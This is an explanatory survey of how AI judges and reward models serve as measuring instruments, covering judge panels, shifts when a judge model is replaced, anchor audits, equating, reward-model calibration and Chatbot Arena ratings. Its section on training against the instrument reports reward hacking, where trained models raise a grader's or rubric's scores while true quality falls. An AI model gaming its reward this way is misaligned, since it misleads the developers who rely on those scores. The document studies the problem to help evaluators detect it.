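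Zhu makes a similar criticism of Choi, Park and colleagues' *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). They estimate reliability from several variants of a prompt, which does give information about the judge, but they also take a value below 0.7 to mean that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Their results fit Zhu's objection. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether chatbot replies were understandable, and at least 0.80 when rating images. If nearly all the replies were understandable, there was little real variation for any judge to detect.

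Anand's reliability coefficient also depends on how much the systems really differ, because those differences are in its numerator. Anand prefers the minimum detectable difference partly because it doesn't include them. A project still needs gold labels to find out how often a judge is wrong.

### What a panel of judges can fix

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's severity and partiality. Anand tested this by averaging the scores of two and three judges, and the interaction shrank almost exactly as the formula predicts.

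A panel of judges can be used without multiplying the number of judgments. CyclicJudge assigns answers to the judges in turn, so that each judge grades an equal share of every model's answers and the judges' offsets cancel as they would if every judge had graded everything. With five judgments per MT-Bench question, a single random judge picked a different winner than the full panel did in 51% of simulated trials, compared with 20% for CyclicJudge. The rate was 27% when all five judges graded one answer per question, higher than CyclicJudge's because fewer different answers were averaged.

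What a panel can't remove is error that its members share. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. No number of similar judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses from RewardBench. The three come from different companies and were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges. A statistical test that counts each of their votes as separate evidence will therefore be overconfident. With a panel of ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, this mistake produced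 a false appearance of significance in up to 28% of the comparisons. Averaging the votes on each item first and then testing across items avoids it.

A majority vote can do worse than the best member of the panel. On one language-inference dataset, the nine judges' majority was right on 77.7% of items and the best single judge on 84.2%. Of the other two language-inference datasets, the best judge was 2.5 points more accurate than the majority on one and 0.2 points less accurate on the other. But a team needs gold labels to find out which judge is best, and without them a panel is a reasonable protection against picking a bad one.

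Anand's finding that the interaction shrinks with every added judge is consistent with this. Anand measures partiality as a departure from the judges' average, so a preference that all the judges share counts as part of a system's real quality. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the consensus of three experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

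Judges could share a preference for longer responses. On the three public item sets, longer responses tended to score higher, and length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since a longer answer can be more complete. On Anand's screened items, which set explicit limits on length and format, the correlation between length and score disappeared.

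## What happens when the judge model is replaced

*Version shift* is the change in scores when a different version of the judge grades the same outputs. It breaks the calibration chain even if the new version is better and the prompt and gold labels stay the same, because the project measured its error rates on the old version.

Take the earlier grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, which accepts 66% of outputs when 60% are correct. Suppose its successor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. Its J is 0.65 instead of 0.60, so it discriminates slightly better. On the same outputs it accepts

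$$0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.54$$

A project that still corrects with the old error rates gets (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60, or 40%. Anyone who compares that with last month's 60% will conclude that the evaluated model has become much worse.

### Announced, silent and forced changes

A replacement is easiest to handle when it is announced, because the project can run both versions on the same outputs before it switches. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated (still usable, but with a shutdown date) or shut down. It said in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 message to its customers, that it would deprecate a set of older models over the next three to six months.

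A judge model can change silently while its name stays the same. Model names are often aliases for dated snapshots. For example, a user's list in the *Deprecation notice* thread has "gpt-4o" pointing to the snapshot of 6 August 2024. If a company points an alias at another snapshot, the project's judge changes without any change to its code. Intermediaries can cause the same confusion. In *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, Make told users of its automation platform that GPT-4.1 would handle requests to several retired GPT-4 models, and that menus might still display the old names. Despite this notice, someone who reads the settings a year later could easily report the wrong judge.

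The worst case is when the provider withdraws the old judge, because nobody can run it again to compare it with the new one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through, when the provider restricted it as a legacy model. The model had already graded all the Portuguese essays, but the study has no scores from it for the English ones.

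### Origin, order and resolution

People who plan evaluations often assume that a newer judge will be harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this and found no consistent direction. They also argue that the average shift is the wrong thing to look at first. They write the score that version v gives to an output x as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

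Here z(x) lists the output's quality on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the sum into a score. A new version of the judge can change w, b or g.

If only the offset b changes, the origin of the scale moves and every output shifts the same way. The ranking doesn't change, so a project can recalibrate.

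If the new judge weights the criteria differently, it can rank the outputs differently. Suppose one proposal scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another scores 5 and 7. A judge that weights the criteria equally gives both a 6. A new judge that puts 80% of the weight on soundness gives them 7.2 and 5.4. A conversion table can't turn a 6 into both numbers, so the project has to rescore the outputs with the new judge.

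If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses *resolution*, meaning it gives almost everything the same score. Recalibrating such scores is pointless, so Zhang and Yang advise withholding the judge.

For their experiment, they collected 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, with reviewers' soundness scores and lists of verified flaws. Three pairs of open-weight models scored them under identical instructions. Anyone can store the exact files of an open-weight model, so differences in the scores must come from the judge. Of the proposals, 48 served as *anchors*, a fixed set for comparing versions, and included 12 clean proposals and 12 flawed ones. The other 300 formed the pool. Shifts and separations below are in standard deviations, and the last two columns give Kendall's tau on the pool:

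| Replacement | Average shift, anchors | Average shift, pool | Separation of clean from flawed | Tau, old against new | Tau, same version run twice (old; new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 |

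Replacing the old version of Qwen with the new one mostly shifts all the scores by a similar amount. The two versions rank the proposals somewhat differently, but each version's ranking also changes when it is rerun.

Gemma 4 ranked the proposals in a different order from the previous version, although its average score shifted only slightly. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers liked least, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they liked best. This looks like an improvement. Gemma 4 also tracked the reviewers' soundness scores best of the six judges, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. So the better judge's scores may be the hardest to reconcile with the old ones.

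Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution, with 93% of its pool scores at a single value. It still seemed to respond to the content of the proposals. It wrote a different justification for each, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones, which its predecessor had not done. It failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in scores, and the same model scored 48 pieces of code normally.

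Zhang and Yang also report how much of the top 30% of proposals changed when the judge was replaced: 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. But where 93% of scores are equal, the rule for breaking ties decides most of the top 30%. A later analysis in the same paper, which subtracts the turnover from rerunning one version, implies totals of about 38%, 52% and 34%. The rank correlations in the table are probably a safer guide than these percentages.

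To test whether the versions differ only in background knowledge of each proposal's subject, Zhang and Yang gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same extracted facts. The gap between versions hardly changed, and irrelevant facts in the same format reduced it at least as much. The extracted facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so notes from an expert might still help.

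### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors from the project's own field, before the new version scores anything important. It has three checks:

1. Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half of the scores fall on one value, or the separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30, withhold it.
2. Has the order changed? If the versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
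3. Has the origin moved? If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change, recalibrate on the anchors.

They settled the thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two commercial pairs. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 more lenient than its "flash" model. The audit recommended recalibration for both pairs. In a larger test of the GPT pair on 220 proposals, the share of changed decisions was 33% before recalibration, far above the 12.5% estimated from the anchors. Recalibration reduced it to 19%.

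These trials used only the resolution and origin thresholds. If the order check had been applied literally, it would also have been triggered for Qwen and for the GPT pair (tau on the anchors was 0.85 between versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 within them), and the advice would have been to rescore everything. A project should consider how far agreement between versions falls below the repeat-run level, since almost any replacement will lower it a little.

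The anchors also have to span the whole scale. The old Gemma had scored all 48 anchors between 6 and 8, so a conversion fitted on them was badly wrong for proposals outside that range. About 24 anchors were enough for judges that still worked, as long as the set included both clean and flawed examples.

### Severity shifts that correlation doesn't show

Sunkavalli's larger study used 2,377 school essays, of which 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were in English. Twelve judges from four providers graded each essay three times, except that Sonnet 4 graded only the Brazilian ones. ENEM scores run from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56.

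The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. Quadratic weighted kappa, unlike correlation, falls when a judge is too harsh:

| Replacement | Shift in average score | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
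| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain. Correlation didn't fall in any of them, so a team that watched only correlation would have approved the change to Sonnet 4.6 and then seen its students' scores drop by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Sunkavalli had predicted that kappa would stay flat too, but it clearly moved in four of the five cases. Even so, a team can't tell from kappa whether scores went up or down, or by how much.

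The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual graders. This weakens any claim about which judge is right, but it doesn't affect the shifts, because those come from comparing two versions of the judge on the same essays.

Detecting such a shift takes little grading. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that has both versions grade the same 20 essays and runs a paired t-test on the differences. It detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest in the study, their average over 20 essays has a standard error of 47/√20, or 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is too small to detect reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

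### Upgrades without a gain in accuracy

Recalibrating for a new judge would be easier to justify if the new judge were reliably more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) looked for gains in accuracy on four sets of human-labelled judgments. They compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

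Only two of 18 comparisons showed a significant gain after correction for multiple testing, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the 4-billion-parameter one. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46% with the smallest model to 62% with the larger one. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the sets of paired responses. Stronger judges had less position bias but still showed some, and MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

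A replacement can do harm even when the test shows no significant gain. The test compares the number of items that only the old version gets right with the number that only the new version gets right. If the two versions disagree on 60 of LLMBar's 419 items and each is right on 30 of those, their accuracy is identical, though about one verdict in seven has changed. Accuracy can also stay the same while sensitivity rises and specificity falls, which would invalidate a correction that uses the old rates.

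### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Companies also use judges to monitor products that are already running. When the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two using anchors, which are items with human labels. The current judge regrades one random anchor after every few new outputs. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

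Testing for a change after every new score makes false alarms more likely, because a test with a 5% error rate can raise one each time it is run. On streams where nothing had changed, repeating an ordinary test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. Li instead treats each regraded anchor as a bet that the judge has changed, starting with one unit of money and raising an alarm if the total reaches 100. If the judge is unchanged, every bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, however often the total is checked. Li runs ten of these tests in parallel, one for each direction of change on each of five criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

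A similar process monitors the product's scores for a drop. The method attributes the drop to the product if only this process raises an alarm, and to the judge if the anchors also trigger one, either earlier or within a set number of outputs afterwards.

Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrade per five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors and one regrade per 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. This is not a hard test of attribution, because the product monitor checks only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it.

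A stricter scoring prompt is a better test. It lowered most scores and triggered false alarms about the product, but the method correctly identified the judge as the problem in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. In half of those runs, the product had also become worse. Even then, the method reports only the problem with the judge, by design, because the product's scores are no longer trustworthy. A team that gets this result should recalibrate and check the product again before assuming it is fine.

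The system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade every output. It was also slow to detect the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, typically needing about 500 outputs, or 100 anchor regrades, on the first dataset. When a provider announces a change in advance, regrading all the anchors at once is quicker.

### What each remedy costs

*Pinning* means requesting a dated snapshot of a model instead of an alias. It costs nothing at first, but it only lasts until the provider withdraws the snapshot, and Zhang and Yang warn that the provider may still change how it runs the model. A project that pays for the hardware can keep an open-weight judge indefinitely, but the judge will keep making the same mistakes. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) examined Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems with its own judge. When that judge disagreed with GPT-5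 mini, experts found Omni-MATH's judge wrong 96.4% of the time.

*Anchor sets* are the cheapest way to notice a change. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, or 0.4 cents each, so having one judge grade 20 essays three times costs about 25 cents. This doesn't require human labels, but they are needed to find out which version is closer to the truth. The old labels are still valid, so a project that kept its calibration set can use it to measure the new judge's error rates without paying for new gold labels. In the example at the start, the new rates give (0.54 − 0.15)/0.65, or 60%, the same as before.

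*Equating* converts scores from one scale to another. The simplest method adds a constant so that the means match. Linear equating also matches the spread. If the old judge's scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and the new judge's have a mean of 367 and a standard deviation of 80, a new score of 407 is half a standard deviation above the mean and becomes 550. Equipercentile equating matches ranks, so a score at the new judge's 90th percentile becomes the score at the old judge's 90th percentile.

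Sunkavalli tested all three methods by converting judges' scores to the human scale with 100 human-scored essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160 with a constant and 154 with linear equating. It fell only to 178 with equipercentile equating, which has too many values to estimate from so few essays. A constant estimated from just ten essays reduced the error to 167. Most of the error remained in every case because equating corrects averages, not disagreements about particular essays. Equating therefore works much better for group averages. Anchoring each Sonnet version separately reduced the false 133-point drop to almost zero, with a standard error of 6.6 points for any one project.

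Equating, which converts old scores to the new judge's scale, fails where the two judges rank outputs differently. Zhang and Yang tried several conversions on Gemma, and every one predicted the new scores worse than the unconverted old scores did. Equating also requires outputs that both judges have graded, so a project must have both grade the same outputs before the old judge becomes unavailable.

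Regrading every old output with the new judge is the only remedy that works when the new judge changes the ranking. It puts all the evaluated models on one scale, though it can't change the scores in published papers. At 0.4 cents a call, regrading 50 models' answers to 1,000 questions would cost about $200. Long reports cost more to regrade, and regrading is impossible if nobody saved the outputs.

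| Remedy | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | None, or hardware for an open-weight judge | Provider may withdraw the version; old mistakes stay |
| Anchor set | 20 to 100 outputs per check | Detects a shift but doesn't repair it |
| Equating | About 100 outputs with scores on both scales | Can't restore a changed order |
| Regrading | One or more calls per saved output | Needs the outputs; old publications keep the old scores |

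### A benchmark that changed its judge

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the long reports that AI systems wrote for DeepResearch Bench's 100 research tasks. In April 2026 the benchmark's maintainers announced that they would replace the model because Google would deprecate it on 17 June. They planned to compare several newer models with human judgments and choose the one that agreed best. During May they would accept scores from both the old and new judges, rank them on separate leaderboards, and gradually regrade earlier submissions. In June they would stop accepting the old judge's scores and retire its rankings.

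So the plan did not convert any old scores. A system would enter the new ranking only after the new judge had graded its reports, which was possible because the benchmark requires teams to submit the reports themselves. Separate leaderboards also made sense because the competition was close. In mid-April the leading systems had 57.00, 56.67 and 56.23 points, so even a small shift in scores between judge versions could have changed the winner if it affected the systems unequally.

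Steel.dev lists results for DRACO, another benchmark of research reports, from three judges in one table. It warns that the choice of judge changes scores by 10 to 25 points, and it labels each row with the judge used.

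## Reward models as measuring instruments

Developers train a reward model on human labels, whereas they use such labels to check a prompted judge. This difference changes what the scores mean and what comparing them with human judgments can show.

### From choices to scores

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then modify a language model to output a single number, r, and train it to give preferred responses higher numbers.

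The *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use its standard form, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the responses score 2.0 and 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted probability that the person chose the first response is 0.77. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.26 if the person chose the first response and 1.46 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average penalty.

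A judge would give the same verdicts if the project had never collected any gold labels. A reward model trained on other people's choices would give other scores. In OIML's terms, training is adjustment, so a reward model still needs a calibration afterwards. (The contrast isn't absolute, since developers often use human preferences to train the language models that serve as judges.)

### A scale without a zero

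Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 12.0 has a 0.77 probability of being preferred to one that scores 10.8, and any other two scores that differ by 1.2 give the same probability. Only differences affect the predicted choices, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and a negative score doesn't mean that a response is bad. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that statisticians have to add a constraint to fix the zero point, for example that all scores sum to zero.

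Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so in principle each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero point. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons are meaningful only between items connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, their choices can't determine whether a poem should score higher than a program.

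Comparing scores from two reward models requires an anchor, a set of responses that both have scored. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every reward model's scores so that the responses of their starting model averaged zero. Even after such a shift, the same difference in quality can produce different gaps in score. If careful annotators prefer the better of two responses 77% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices learns a gap of 1.2 points, but if hurried annotators prefer it only 65% of the time, the gap is 0.62.

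A single reward model can compare two evaluated models that answered the same prompts, because each prompt's offset cancels when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's. Comparing responses to different prompts is riskier, though trained reward models seem to learn something useful about prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models pick the top 30% of a pool of responses to 378 prompts. The picks had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for random picks. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the picks' average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

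The usual accuracy figure doesn't test this ability. In the same study, a model trained on differences within prompts ranked responses to the same prompt correctly 76.1% of the time. A model that had also learned each prompt's average rating was correct 75.3% of the time, but its picks across prompts were 0.12 points better.

### Noise in the labels

Annotators disagree about preferences at least as much as they do about criteria. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers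 about 63% of the time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of overall preferences, but on 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.53% when they judged only safety, so some of the disagreement came from weighing the two against each other.

Newer datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their makers remove disagreement before measuring it. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team improved its process and kept only the three annotations that agreed best. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a set labelled by specialists. That team also kept only the three closest of up to five votes, and dropped items where even those were far apart. Suppose five people vote −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2 and drops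 both votes for the first response. The specialists may well be more consistent than crowd workers, but the 0.890 can't show by how much.

Random label noise does little damage to training because, with enough comparisons, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random and found that accuracy hardly changed until the noise became heavy. The models mainly became less confident, which fits the shrinking gap in the example above.

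Biases that annotators share don't cancel out, so the reward model learns them, and testing it against new choices by the same annotators won't expose them. Training pushes the model towards the low end of the bounds for two links, where it repeats most of the annotators' systematic errors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that testing with the same labellers "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

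In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowd and expert judgments on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A reward model that matched the crowd's choice on all of these pairs would be 100% accurate on held-out crowd labels, yet it would choose the response that both experts rejected on 9.2% of them. The groups probably disagree more often on the other pairs, which are harder, but the experts are a weak reference there, since the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs across the whole dataset.

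### How developers check reward models

RewardBench 2, a widely used check on reward models, avoids preference labels where it can. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In a sixth category, Ties, questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers. The model has to score all of them above the wrong ones, and it gets more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

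Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses the models picked from sets of 16.

The benchmark predicted much less about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The team trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results. Some top-scoring reward models gave much worse results, mainly because the team had built them from a different starting model than the language model's. The two starting models could be as similar as differently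 fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model.

Later work has found the same weakness. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning and have similar accuracy on three benchmarks. When each was used to train a language model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving while the other collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's higher score on the first RewardBench did not reliably lead to a better chat model, and training with a small reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer.

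One reason a reward model's accuracy can poorly predict the results of training is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the effect of a mistake depends on the language model being trained. A wrong score has little effect if the language model almost never writes that response. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because training might otherwise settle on that response. Accuracy measures that weight mistakes by their harm usually predicted the results of training better, but sometimes still poorly.

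### Selection favours positive errors

Suppose a reward model scores four responses, and its errors average zero:

| Response | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | +1 | 5 |

Best-of-4 picks B. B is better than a random pick, which would average 5.5 in quality, but it is not the best response, and its score is 2 points too high. A response usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it.

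Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of each to expect. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality of a response is

$$\text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 4 and error has one of 3. This reward model would pick the better of two random responses 80% of the time. Its scores have a standard deviation of 5, and 16/25 (64%) of any score is quality:

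| Responses to choose from | Average score of the winner | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

A calibration on random responses would correctly show an average error of zero, but applying that result to the highest-scoring response in each group of 16 would overestimate its quality by 3.2 points.

In this example, a calibration curve would work where the average error fails, because multiplying any score by 0.64 gives the right expected quality. But a curve needs enough data at the highest scores to be reliable there. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, note that when the highest-scoring of 64 responses is selected, it comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A calibration set of 200 random responses contains about two responses from that top 1%.

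The shape of the curve at the top also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues prove that with normally distributed errors of constant size, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set always helps. If large errors are moderately more common than that, as in a Laplace distribution, the chosen response's quality levels off but stays above that of a random response. An extreme score stops carrying information about quality only if very large errors are much more common still, as in Student's t-distribution. The chosen response's quality then eventually falls back to that of a random response. If the reward model errs most on bad responses, the chosen response can be worse than a random one.

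They then examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. Failures this bad seem to be uncommon at these sample sizes. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of responses sampled would help.

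### Training against the instrument

Best-of-n chooses among responses the language model already writes, but training changes what the model writes, so even a good calibration curve can stop being valid.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this *overoptimization* in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people and labelled the data for smaller "proxy" models. The team then optimized against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

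$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. The experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, because its gold model is right by definition.

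Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain from the data. More data helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The pattern held even when random noise had flipped 33.6% of the labels.

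Prompted judges have the same problem when developers train against them. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained a small language model on HealthBench with a GPT model as judge. The judge's scores rose while those from a separate panel of stronger judges fell. The training judge had been giving credit for information that the responses did not contain.

A more accurate judge doesn't solve this problem if the criteria are incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model when they applied the written criteria and the untrained one when they judged the responses as a whole. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The criteria rewarded adding content, and few penalized padding or mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found that responses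 covered more criteria after training but were less appropriate by physicians' standards. Changing only how the criteria were combined into a score affected this decline.

A project that uses a grader for selection or training therefore needs human labels on the resulting outputs. In the best-of-16 example, labelling 200 winners would measure the 3.2-point overestimate with a standard uncertainty of about 0.2 points. The measured overestimate would apply only to groups of 16 from the same language model. After further training, the project needs new labels, which it can also use to retrain the reward model. By Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score but doesn't recover the loss from selecting on random error.

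## Crowd preference arenas as the reference for automated benchmarks

The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known public source of human judgments for checking graders. Several automated benchmarks are considered credible because their rankings closely match Arena's.

### How an arena produces a rating

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because so many different people would find it hard to apply one scoring scale consistently.

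The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each evaluated model one rating instead of scoring each response. On the rating scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%.

Each rating comes with an interval. If a model faces evenly matched opponents, n votes give its rating a standard uncertainty of about 347/√n points, or 2.1 points for 27,000 votes. Published intervals are a little wider than this implies. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, Claude Fable 5 led in early September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. A 2-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of the time, and the intervals overlap almost entirely, so the two models were effectively tied.

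### Three benchmarks checked against the votes

Collecting thousands of votes takes too long for a developer who wants to test a new version every day. So researchers built benchmarks in which a language model votes instead of people, and checked the results against the arena's.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes. On six models' answers to MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, on 85% of votes, while the labellers agreed with one another on 81%. On about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering nine models, GPT-4 agreed with the site's visitors on 87%. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which together make up over a third of the arena votes. With those included, agreement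 with the visitors was 64%.

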